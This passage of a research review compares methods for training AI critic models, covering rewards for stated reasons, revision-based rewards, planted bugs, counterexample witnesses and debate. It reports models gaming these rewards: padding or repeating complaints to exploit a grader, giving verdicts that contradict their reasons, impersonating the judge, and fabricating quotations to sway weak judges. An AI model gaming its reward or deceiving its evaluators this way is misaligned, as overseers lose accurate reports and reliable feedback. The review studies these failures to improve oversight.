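| Lai and colleagues, 8B | Average of three tests | 75.3 | 75.5 |
| Lai and colleagues, 14B | Average of three tests | 76.4 | 78.0 |

Rewarding reasons improved the verdicts on average in every comparison, though often by only a point or two. Wang, Wang and colleagues report an average of 64.8 for their critic, which would make the gain 3.2 points, but its scores on the seven tests average 63.4, so the gain is 1.9 points. The critic did better on all seven tests.

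The largest gains are on JudgeBench, which tests knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. RM-Bench pairs good and bad answers written in different styles, so a critic that prefers long or heavily formatted answers does badly on it. The gains of two to three points on RM-Bench suggest that the critics relied a little less on length and formatting. Wang, Liu and colleagues list no scores for the untrained models on these two tests, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from improving the starting model and how much from avoiding damage to it.

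A human critique also contains far more information than a label, so a critic that learned from both should do better than one that learned from labels alone. This could explain the gains even if verdict-only training doesn't teach shortcuts.

R-Align had a much larger effect on critiques than on verdicts. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts whose critiques failed Gemini 3 Pro's check.

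| Critic and test | Before training | Verdict-only reward | R-Align |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, HelpSteer3 | 45.8 | 44.6 | 34.6 |
| 8B, RewardBench 2 | 24.6 | 25.9 | 21.7 |
| 8B, PPE-Preference | 45.2 | 47.4 | 34.9 |
| 14B, HelpSteer3 | 40.0 | 46.9 | 29.2 |
| 14B, RewardBench 2 | 20.1 | 29.0 | 14.6 |
| 14B, PPE-Preference | 36.9 | 45.7 | 26.9 |

R-Align's critics beat both the untrained models and the verdict-only critics. On PPE-Preference, the two trained 14B critics gave right verdicts equally often (65.7%), but the share of those verdicts with failing critiques differed by almost 19 points. A developer who compared only the critics' accuracy would have seen no benefit from R-Align.

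But Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference critiques for both training and testing, and it graded the tests. A critic that learned to stress whatever Gemini tends to stress would score better on these tests even if it found no more real faults. The improvement on HelpSteer3 is more convincing because human comments constrained Gemini's references there. Human ratings of the critiques before and after training would show how much they really improved.

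Wang, Liu and colleagues measured large gains in rationale consistency on HelpSteer3 but slight gains on creative writing, which their critic hadn't trained on.

### How critics gamed the reward for reasons

Wang, Wang and colleagues first measured similarity by recall, the share of the human arguments that appear in the critique. Their critic began listing too many complaints, which raised its reward while its benchmark scores fell. If a person named two faults and the critic lists twenty complaints that include both, recall is 1, even though the other eighteen may be worthless. F1 is only 0.18, because precision is 0.1.

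Switching to F1 stopped the long lists of different complaints, but in long training runs the critic began to repeat the same complaint. Its outputs became very long, the reward for reasons climbed implausibly and the reward for verdicts fell. A correctly computed F1 shouldn't reward repetition, since each human argument can match only once, so the critic was probably exploiting errors in GPT-5-mini's counting. The team then instructed GPT-5-mini to check for repeated points first and give a score of zero if it found any.

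Average precision has some of recall's weakness, because reasons after the last match don't lower the score. A critic can therefore add more complaints to the end of its list and raise its score if any happen to match. The one-to-one matching only prevents a single vague reason from counting several times.

Wang, Liu and colleagues also tried rewarding the reasons alone. The critic gave verdicts that contradicted its own reasons, because nothing in the reward depended on the verdict. For instance, it might correctly report that program A leaves out n and then prefer program A. Multiplying the reward for the reasons by the correctness of the verdict removed the problem.

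Wang, Wang and colleagues tested a milder version in which the critic could earn the bonus for its reasons even when its verdict was wrong. The critic's average accuracy fell by 0.6 points. They call this decrease substantial, which seems too strong for a single run, but the critic's reward for reasons also stagnated or declined late in training.

### Stretching a small supply of human critiques

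Most preference data comes without written reasons. Of the 164,000 comparisons that Wang, Wang and colleagues used, only the 36,000 from HelpSteer3 had human critiques. The simplest approach is to reward reasons where critiques exist and verdicts alone elsewhere. In an experiment that treated half of HelpSteer3 as if it had no critiques, this approach did worse than rewarding verdicts alone throughout the data. The team attributes this to a conflict between the two rewards.

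They therefore trained a scoring model, MetaRM, to predict the reward a critique would have earned if a human critique had been available. MetaRM learned from the comparisons that had human critiques and then scored the critic's output on the others. Before each update to the critic, they also updated MetaRM on the critic's latest output.

These updates matter because the critic's writing changes during training. A frozen MetaRM started out about as accurate as the updated one but got steadily worse. The effect on the finished critics was modest. A critic built on a 7B Qwen model averaged 53.5% accuracy without MetaRM, 54.9% with a frozen one and 55.5% with an updated one. A critic built on an 8B Llama model averaged 61.7%, 62.7% and 63.6%. Updating MetaRM too fast, with twice the learning rate and two passes over each batch, reduced the Qwen critic's accuracy to 54.1%.

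EnGRICH, the method of Li and colleagues, replaces MetaRM's single number with a short list of points that a good critique of the two answers should make. One model, the rubric generator, reads the task and the answers and writes between one and five of these keypoints. A second model labels each keypoint as matched if the critique covers it correctly, missing if the critique leaves it out or covers only part of it, and incorrect if the critique contradicts it. With m matched, u missing and e incorrect keypoints, the critique's score is

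$$q = \frac{2m}{2m+u+2e}$$

The reward for a right verdict is 1 + 0.5q, and a wrong verdict gets nothing.

Suppose a critic compares the off-by-one program (A) with the repaired copy (B), and the keypoints are that A's loop leaves out n, that A returns 6 when n is 4, and that B returns the right total. If the critic makes the first point, omits the second and claims that B's total is wrong, the critique scores 2/(2 + 1 + 2), or 0.4. It would have scored 0.5 if the critic had said nothing about B, so a false statement lowers the score more than an omission does.

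That holds only for statements about the keypoints. A critique that covers all three correctly but also claims that the variable name s will crash the program still scores 1, because no keypoint mentions the name. DeepSeekMath-V2 has the opposite gap, since its meta-verifier detects invented faults but not missed ones. R-Align's check covers both kinds of mistake, but a single pass or fail gives the critic less information about what to change.

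EnGRICH also uses the labelled keypoints when all eight of a critic's verdicts on a comparison are wrong, which leaves GRPO with nothing to reinforce. It gives the critic one of its failed critiques with the keypoints and their labels, without revealing the right answer, and asks for a revision. If the new verdict is right, the revision replaces the failed critique in the group. Training then makes the critic more likely to produce the revision when given only the original task.

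Li and colleagues first trained the rubric generator on keypoints that a stronger model, Qwen3.7-Max, had extracted from 12,000 human critiques. They then trained it on another 48,000 comparisons that had only preference labels, rewarding it when its keypoints gave higher scores to critiques with right verdicts than to critiques with wrong ones. This again rewards agreement with a label, though the reward now applies to the rubric generator rather than directly to the critic. A rubric could earn that reward by listing complaints about the losing answer, even if they weren't why it lost. GPT-5.5 checked a sample of keypoints and found that this training made them more accurate, which is somewhat reassuring, but Li and colleagues say their method doesn't rule out reward hacking.

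### Two earlier methods fail to beat verdict-only training

Li and colleagues trained critics with their own method and two of the earlier methods, starting from two different models. The table gives the average percentage of correct verdicts across seven tests.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9 | 63.1 |
| Verdict-only reward | 65.9 | 67.4 |
| Method of Wang, Liu and colleagues | 65.9 | 66.6 |
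| RM-NLHF | 66.3 | 67.2 |
| EnGRICH | 69.2 | 70.3 |

On Gemma3-12B, neither earlier method did better than a verdict-only reward. This is only a minor failure for the method of Wang, Liu and colleagues, whose critic used a fifth of the training data and still came within a point of the verdict-only critic. RM-NLHF's result is harder to explain away, because it used all 60,000 comparisons and a similar proportion of human critiques to the original experiment. Its original gain of 1.9 points shrank to 0.3 on one model and became a loss of 0.2 on the other.

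The differences are small enough that a second run could reverse them. The original RM-NLHF critic also started at only 52% accuracy, so it may have had more to learn from human critiques than the stronger models in the rerun. Still, a developer can't assume that either method will improve a new model's verdicts.

EnGRICH's lead of about three points over verdict-only training is more robust, since it appears on all seven tests for both models. Li and colleagues also trained Gemma3-12B with parts of the method removed:

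| Version of EnGRICH | Right verdicts, average of seven tests | Right verdicts with unsound critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 70.3 | 17.1 |
| No revision of failed critiques | 69.3 | 19.9 |
| No reward for reasons | 68.2 | 25.8 |
| Reasons used only where human critiques exist | 67.4 | 22.1 |
| Rubric generator frozen after initial training | 66.7 | 23.0 |

The version that used reasons only on the 12,000 comparisons with human critiques had the same accuracy as verdict-only training. With a frozen rubric generator, accuracy was lower still. The gain therefore seems to depend on extending the keypoints to the other 48,000 comparisons and continuing to train the generator, much as MetaRM worked better when the team kept updating it. Some of the gain may also come from Qwen3.7-Max, whose knowledge reached the critic through the keypoints.

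The last column supports the main argument for these rewards more directly. Removing the reward for reasons raised the share of correct verdicts that came with unsound critiques from 17.1% to 25.8%, a larger change than removing any other part caused. Even with the complete method, about one correct verdict in six lacked adequate support. GPT-5.5 graded the critiques by comparing them with human ones.

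### When the human critique misses the fault

All four methods for preference data take human reasons from HelpSteer3, so they may share its annotators' blind spots. Wang, Wang and colleagues warn that its critiques may not suit people from other regions or cultures, and that their method can't be used on open-ended tasks without human critiques. Wang, Liu and colleagues argue that collecting reasons adds little work, since annotators who have to explain their choices also choose more carefully. They add that existing models can't yet replace the annotators, because even the strongest recover less than half of the points humans make.

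A point missing from the reference can do more harm in training than in an audit. Suppose an annotator rejects the off-by-one program because it has no comments, and a critic rejects it because the loop leaves out n. A verdict-only reward gives this critic the full reward. R-Align gives it no reward, so training discourages the better diagnosis. RM-NLHF does less harm because it withholds only the bonus, but a critic that complains about the missing comments would still earn more.

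This will happen more often as critics get better than the annotators at finding faults. For proofs and code, a developer can avoid the problem by checking whether a reported fault is real, as the meta-verifier does, rather than whether a person also reported it. No comparable check exists for the claim that a comforting message sounds insincere.

### Whether the stated reasons produced the verdict

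A critic could also earn all of these rewards by choosing the longer program and then writing the reasons a careful reviewer would give. Wang, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a judge's written reasoning often justifies a decision reached on other grounds. Their critic lists its reasons before its verdict, so the reasons can shape the verdict but don't necessarily do so. The experiment that rewarded only the reasons showed how easily the reasons and verdict can disagree. Multiplying the two rewards forces the written reasons and verdict to agree, but a critic can achieve that by fitting either one to the other.

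"The loop ends at n − 1" is equally useful to a programmer repairing the code whether the critic noticed this before or after deciding that the program was wrong. The difference matters more when the critic supplies the reward for another model, because that model can exploit whatever actually determines the verdict, however good the critiques are.

The improved accuracy on JudgeBench is weak evidence that the critic's reasons affect its verdicts, because better explanations added after the fact wouldn't make the verdicts more accurate. But learning to write better explanations could have improved the model's general understanding of the material without changing how it decides. A more direct test would replace the critic's reasons with reasons for the opposite choice, let it continue, and check whether its verdict changes. If the verdict stays the same, the critic is deciding on some other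 basis.

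## Rewarding critics for what their critiques achieve

Rewarding a critic for its stated reasons requires a grader to judge whether those reasons are good. Developers can avoid this by having a second model revise the work using the critique, then checking the result. A rewrite of `sum_to` will probably pass its unit tests if the critique identified the loop as the problem, but not if it blamed the variable name. Other methods reward the critic for finding a bug that a person planted, supplying a counterexample, or persuading a judge. All of these methods still measure diagnosis only indirectly, and their weaknesses differ.

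### Rewarding successful revisions

In RefCritic, the system of Tang and colleagues, the model that solved a math problem reads the critic's suggestions and writes eight new solutions. If s is the share of these that reach the right answer, the critic's reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the verdict is wrong}\\ 1 & \text{if it rightly approves a correct solution}\\ 1+\lambda s & \text{if it rightly rejects a wrong solution}\end{cases}$$

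The team set λ to 0 for the first 600 training steps, the verdict-only stage described earlier, and to 1 for the next 300. Suppose all eight revisions of `sum_to` succeed after the critique about the loop, five succeed after "the logic is flawed", and two succeed after the complaint about the name. With λ at 1, the critiques receive rewards of 2, 1.625 and 1.25, whereas a verdict-only reward gives each 1. The vague critique still scores fairly well because the reviser often finds the fault by itself.

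The formula also favours rejection a little, because rejecting a wrong solution earns up to 2 and approving a correct one earns 1. If half of the revisions would succeed, the critic does best by rejecting any solution with more than a 40% chance of being wrong.

To isolate the effect of the revision reward, Tang and colleagues trained another copy of the Qwen2.5 critic on verdicts alone in both stages. The table gives the percentage of correct answers after revision.

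| Test | Fine-tuned critic | Verdict-only reward in both stages | Revision reward in the second stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 15.0 | 19.6 | 21.2 |
| AIME 2024 | 15.2 | 21.7 | 23.0 |
| OlympiadBench | 46.6 | 53.6 | 55.7 |

The revision reward helped one critic somewhat, adding between 1.3 and 2.1 points after the verdict-only reward had added between 4.6 and 7.0. It hardly helped the critic based on DeepSeek-R1, whose three scores changed by +1.2, −0.7 and −0.1. It also takes a lot of computation, because eight critiques of one solution require 64 revisions.

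### Critics that approve or reject too much

Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, studied what happens when the revision is the only source of reward. Their critic comments on a solution, and a second model, the actor, revises it. They tried three rewards on grade-school math problems:

- The plain reward is 1 if the revised answer is right and 0 otherwise.
- The difference reward is the plain reward minus 1 if the original answer was already right.
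- The correction reward is 1 for turning a wrong answer into a right one, 0.2 for keeping a right answer right, and 0 if the revised answer is wrong.

The plain and difference rewards made critics too cautious, so they protected right answers but did little to get wrong ones fixed. The correction reward made the critic too aggressive, so it got more wrong answers fixed but also led the actor to abandon right ones. Each reward made the critic better at recognising one kind of answer, right or wrong, and worse at recognising the other.

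A rough calculation shows where these habits may come from. The actor solved 66% of the test problems without a critic. Suppose that a rejection leads the actor to fix 30% of its wrong answers and spoil 20% of its right ones, and that it leaves approved answers alone. Under the plain reward, a critic that approves everything averages 0.66 and one that rejects everything averages 0.63. Under the correction reward, the same critics average 0.13 and 0.21. A critic with perfect verdicts would average more under both rewards (0.76 and 0.23), but a critic can earn most of that without telling right answers from wrong ones.

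The difference reward behaves like the plain one. It subtracts the original answer's correctness score, which the critique can't affect, so the ranking of the critiques stays the same.

To fix this, Xi and colleagues first trained the critic on its verdicts alone. In a second stage, they rewarded it for successful revisions, kept a reward of 0.2 for a correct verdict, and penalised it for drifting from the first-stage model. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B, in percent. The revision-only critic uses the method of Xie and colleagues, who first applied it to code.

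| Critic | MATH, answers after revision | MATH, verdicts | GSM8K, answers after revision | GSM8K, verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7 | – | 75.7 | – |
| Fine-tuned | 51.8 | 67.6 | 78.8 | 79.4 |
| Revision reward only | 53.9 | 71.4 | 81.4 | 83.4 |
| Critique-RL | 58.4 | 85.2 | 87.7 | 90.4 |

The two-stage critic improved answers more than the revision-only critic did, and its verdicts were much more accurate. The order of the stages seems to matter less than having both rewards. With a 3-billion-parameter model on MATH, the full method reached 48.6% after revision. Skipping the first stage lowered this by only 1 point, probably because the second stage also rewards verdicts. Skipping the second stage, which left a critic trained only on verdicts, lowered it by 2.7 points to 45.9%, almost the same as the revision-only critic's 46.1%.

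Small differences in these experiments may be noise. Accuracy on a set of multiple-choice problems was 56.7% with the plain reward in the second stage and 53.9% with the difference reward. The two rewards should train the critic the same way on average, so the gap suggests how much scores can vary by chance.

As with RefCritic, better verdicts could explain part of the gain. Xi and colleagues therefore ran a test in which an answer checker identified the wrong answers, so the critic only had to help fix them. Their critic still beat the others, which is good evidence that the critiques themselves had become more useful.

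### Useful critiques that don't diagnose

A critique can lead to a right answer without identifying what was wrong, most simply by including the answer. If the critic solves the problem itself and writes "the total should be 36", the actor can copy the number. The critic must be able to solve the problem to do this, but it needn't know where the original solution went wrong. Tang and colleagues filtered their fine-tuning data to remove examples that risked giving away the solution, but neither their reward nor that of Xi and colleagues penalizes giving away the answer.

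False complaints can also go unpunished. Suppose a critic correctly writes that the loop of `sum_to` ends too early, but also falsely claims that the name `s` will crash the program. The reviser fixes the loop, renames `s` and passes every test, so the critic gets full marks. A successful revision therefore tests whether the critique contained enough to fix the answer, but not whether everything in it was true. It also doesn't reward the critic for pointing out faults that the answer check can't detect, such as an invalid step in a solution with the right final number.

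The reviser may also succeed without help. In the revision test described earlier, Wang, Wang and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro critiques written by 7-billion-parameter critics. Gemini is much stronger than those critics and could probably have solved most of the programming problems alone, so only the five-point gap between RM-NLHF and the verdict-only critic is evidence about the critiques.

Li and colleagues ran a similar test for EnGRICH on mathematics, code and general requests. Two models, one with 32 billion parameters and one with 14 billion, revised their answers after reading critiques from 4-billion-parameter critics. Critiques from EnGRICH led to larger gains than those from critics trained with a verdict-only reward, RM-NLHF or the method of Wang, Liu and colleagues. Because the team measured gains against the models' direct answers, some of each gain may come from having a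 second attempt, though this applies equally to all the critics.

### Scoring the critique and the revision together

In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) measured how much revision improves a model's writing. The tasks were creative writing and research reports, which have no right answer to check against. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote a first draft and then revised it with different kinds of feedback. The first drafts averaged 72.33 on WritingBench, which an AI evaluator scores.

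| Feedback to the reviser | Gain over the first draft |
|---|---|
| None, only a request to improve the draft | 0.97 |
| The same general advice for every draft | 1.01 |
| A critique of a different draft | 0.55 |
| The trained critic's critique of this draft | 2.78 |

About a third of the gain came from revising without a critique. The rest depended on the critique fitting the draft, since revisions were worse with critiques the same critic had written for other drafts than with no critique. Revision tests without these controls can overstate what a critic contributes.

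The team trained this critic with a reward called TAIScore. A larger model, gpt-oss-120B, reads the task, the draft, the critique and the revision. It rates whether the critique names a real and important weakness, whether the reviser followed it, whether that weakness improved, and whether both texts stayed faithful to the task. Its overall score, from 1 to 10, is the critic's reward. If a critique recommends a stronger ending and the revision improves only the dialogue, the critic should get little credit.

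For comparison, the team trained one critic only on whether the revision was better than the draft, and another only on a rating of the critique. Their critiques produced gains of 2.11 and 1.90, respectively. After subtracting the 0.97 gained without any critique, the gain is 1.81 for TAIScore, 1.14 for the revision-only reward and 0.93 for the critique-only reward. Critiques from the untrained gpt-oss-120B produced a gain of only 0.52, although it is 15 times as large as these critics.

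Three people also compared answers to 50 prompts from two models, one trained with the TAIScore critic and the other with gpt-oss-120B as its critic. They preferred the first model's answers on 35 prompts and the second's on 7, and the rest were ties or split votes. They didn't compare TAIScore with the revision-only reward, so the evidence for scoring critique and revision together comes from AI judges. Claude Opus 4.8 rescored 800 of the revisions and agreed with gpt-oss-120B on 78% of the pairs that both ranked.

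Kim and colleagues conclude that a critique's usefulness depends on the reviser that acts on it. In one example, two critics commented on a martial-arts story. The smaller critic suggested a former rival and a larger role for the mentor, and the reviser made most of those changes. The larger critic suggested tying the story's symbols to its characters, climax and ending. An AI judge rated the larger critic's critique higher (9.00 against 8.33), but the reviser carried out only scattered parts of it and scored 3.50 for following it, compared with 8.75 for following the smaller critic's.

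That is a good reason to match a critic to its reader if the aim is a better story. It has a drawback for diagnosis, because a critic can lose reward for naming a serious fault that the reviser can't repair. Over time, the critic may learn to mention only what the reviser can fix. The team retrained the critic as the writing model improved, which raised that model's final score from 75.96 to 76.72 and should loosen this limit somewhat. Their experiments don't show whether the critic stops mentioning harder faults.

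### Bugs that people planted

Another way to check a critique is to test whether it identifies a specific fault that is already known. The bugs that contractors planted for CriticGPT in 2024 are the best-known early example. The critic gets credit for finding the fault even if its wording differs from the reference, and gets none for merely guessing the right verdict.

But checking whether a critic finds a planted bug doesn't show whether it also invents bugs, so a critic could score well by listing every problem a program could conceivably have. McAleese and colleagues therefore had people rate whole critiques, trained a reward model on those ratings, and used it to train CriticGPT. After training, they could also adjust how many problems CriticGPT reported, to balance missed bugs against invented ones.

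Developers have to choose between these errors based on how the critic will be used. A programmer may dismiss a false alarm in seconds or waste an afternoon on it, but an automatic reviser may follow the suggestion and break working code.

### Critiques with a counterexample

A critic can also prove that a fault exists. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) requires each critique to include a "witness", meaning evidence of an error that someone can check without understanding the whole answer. It could be a counterexample to a claim in a proof, a failing test or a contradiction between two lines. For `sum_to`, a witness is that `sum_to(4)` returns 6 when 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 is 10. Anyone can confirm this by running the program, without a reference critique or trust in the critic.

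The team used this rule to compare models, not to train them. Eight models wrote 352 mathematics questions, answered one another's questions and criticised the answers. When a critic and an answerer disagreed, the remaining models voted on the critic's specific claim. If the vote wasn't unanimous, people with advanced degrees in mathematics or computer science judged the claim, spending about 90 hours on the task. An answer counted as correct if no critique of it succeeded.

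Checking such claims was much easier than solving the problems. Even when GPT-3.5, the weakest model, replaced the human adjudicators, the final ranking of the models stayed almost the same. This makes witnesses attractive when the critic knows more than its supervisors.

Witnesses expose false accusations much better than they expose missed faults. If no critic produces a witness, the answer may be right or the critics may have overlooked the error. Marro and colleagues looked at 3,779 pairs in which both answers addressed the same question and had survived criticism. In 160 pairs (4.2%), the answers contradicted each other, so at least one was wrong and no critic had shown it. The true number of missed errors is probably higher, because two wrong answers can agree.

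A critic can also give a valid witness but explain the fault wrongly. It could correctly report that `sum_to(4)` returns 6, which proves that the program is faulty, and then blame the variable name. To check the explanation, a developer could make only the change the critic proposes and run the test again. The function would still return 6 if `s` were renamed, but it would return 10 if the loop's limit were changed. Combining a witness with a minimal repair would test more of the diagnosis than either does alone.

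Anyone who turned this into a training reward would have to deal with critiques that contain several claims. In the benchmark, one confirmed error is enough for the critic to win, regardless of its other claims. The rules allow judges to reject a critique with too many claims. No model tried to win by making many claims, but training would give a critic a reason to do so.

### What authors do with a review

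Scientific papers rarely have failing tests, but their authors respond to reviews. In *ActReview*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used those responses to train a model that states a weakness and suggests a fix. They collected about 40,000 criticisms from public reviews of 15,819 papers and matched each with the part of the authors' reply that addressed it. GPT-5.4 then rewrote each pair as a short diagnosis and a concrete suggestion. If a reviewer complained about weak baselines and the authors promised a particular comparison, the training example would ask for that comparison.

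The model doesn't see the authors' replies, and they affect its reward only indirectly. The team fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on these examples, then trained it with GRPO using a separate checklist for each case. GPT-5.4 wrote the checklists and applied them to the model's output, so the reward depends on GPT-5.4's assessment of the suggestion, not on whether an author used it.

Across 200 cases, people preferred the trained critic's suggestions over GPT-5.1's for guiding revision 56.3% of the time, counting ties as half. Its diagnoses were no more accurate than GPT-5.1's (49.6%), so the training seems to have improved the critic's advice more than its ability to find faults.

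The set-up also makes fault-finding easier than it is for a real reviewer, because the model is given the type of weakness to look for, such as missing theoretical justification. Ma and colleagues tested it on 360 pairs of a paper and a weakness that the paper didn't have. It correctly reported no weakness in 78.3% of cases and invented one in the rest. Its training included no such examples, and adding some might help.

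Author responses are a biased guide to which criticisms matter. Authors sometimes promise a change just to satisfy a mistaken reviewer, and they rarely have a good reply to a fatal flaw. The test includes only criticisms that led to a concrete revision, which leaves out errors in method that can't be fixed and disputes about whether the work is new. A critic that learned only from the included criticisms could become good at suggesting extra experiments and still miss the flaws that justify rejecting a paper.

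### Helping a weaker judge

In a debate, a critic tries to convince a judge that another model's answer is wrong. The hope is that a weak judge can follow an argument about an error it couldn't have found alone. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal tested this in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (May 2026), using programming problems and the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. A strong model gave an answer and defended it, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. In the debate version, a copy of the strong model also said whether it agreed with the answer and argued for its view.

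The table shows how much the critic raised the judge's F1 score, averaged over right and wrong answers. The last two columns give the share of the judge's correct verdicts in which it worked through the problem itself.

| Strong model and judge | Task | Gain in F1, points | Own check, no critic | Own check, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
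| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped in three of the five pairings, although the gain in the first fell to 7.3 points when the judge had a simpler prompt. In those three, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic had no such advantage, and the judge checked less for itself when a critic was present. Because the critic's advantage and the judge's checking went together, the experiment can't show which matters more, and five pairings are too few to establish a general rule.

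Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds of argument changed few verdicts. With the critic's help, the three successful judges scored within 3 points of the critic itself, about what they would have scored by copying its verdicts. The judges' own checking suggests that they didn't simply copy, but we can't tell from the scores alone whether the critic's reasons helped. Giving the judge only "agree" or "disagree", without reasons, would be a useful comparison.

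### Training a critic to persuade

Elasky and colleagues didn't train any models on the judges' verdicts. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind did, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (August 2026). RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge supplies the reward. They trained one model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to play both solver and critic on competition-style mathematics. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, voted eight times on whether the solver's final answer was right. The solver's reward was the share of votes for its answer, and the critic's was the share against it. The team used the true answers only to measure progress.

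Without a critic, the solver soon learned to exploit the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or the absent critic. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell from a peak of 72.6%. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that level. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap from 72.6%. The stable accuracy is more useful than the higher peak, because a developer without true answers wouldn't know when to stop training.

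The critiques themselves were less impressive. The critic often correctly pointed out steps the solver had skipped, but it also quibbled over ambiguous wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. It often acknowledged correct solutions early in training but rarely did later, even though it was instructed to confirm them. This happened because it was rewarded for every vote against the solver, including mistaken ones.

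The critic had a stronger incentive to mislead when the judge was weaker. After the team switched off the judge's private reasoning and limited its answers to fewer than 50 words, the critic fabricated quotations and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and the judge often accepted these claims. In early runs without a word limit, the critic won almost every debate by writing at length. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left little room to explain a subtle error.

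A policy can improve even if its critic argues dishonestly. In one run with the weak judge, the team instructed both players to mislead. The solver learned to ignore the instruction and reached about the same peak accuracy as in an ordinary debate with that judge, but the critic kept inventing arithmetic errors. A developer who saw only the solver's accuracy could wrongly conclude that the critic had learned to diagnose errors.

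Kenton and colleagues also trained the critic alone, on solutions from a fixed model, using the true answers to compute the reward. One version used a verdict-only reward, given when the critic's own assessment matched the true label. It learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well. Another version was rewarded for convincing the judge of the true verdict, and it improved only slowly. The team suspects that the judge's votes were too noisy or that it changed its verdict too rarely. If the judge reaches the same verdict whatever the critic writes, good and bad critiques earn the same reward, so the critic can't learn which are better.

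The two rewards measure different things, as Kenton and colleagues point out, and convincing a stubborn judge is harder than giving a correct verdict, so this result doesn't show that matching the label is the better way to train a critic. A critic rewarded for convincing the judge of the truth has a reason to write a persuasive critique, though a false argument for the right verdict would earn the same reward. The team did not analyse what either critic wrote, so the experiment can't show which was better at finding the actual errors.
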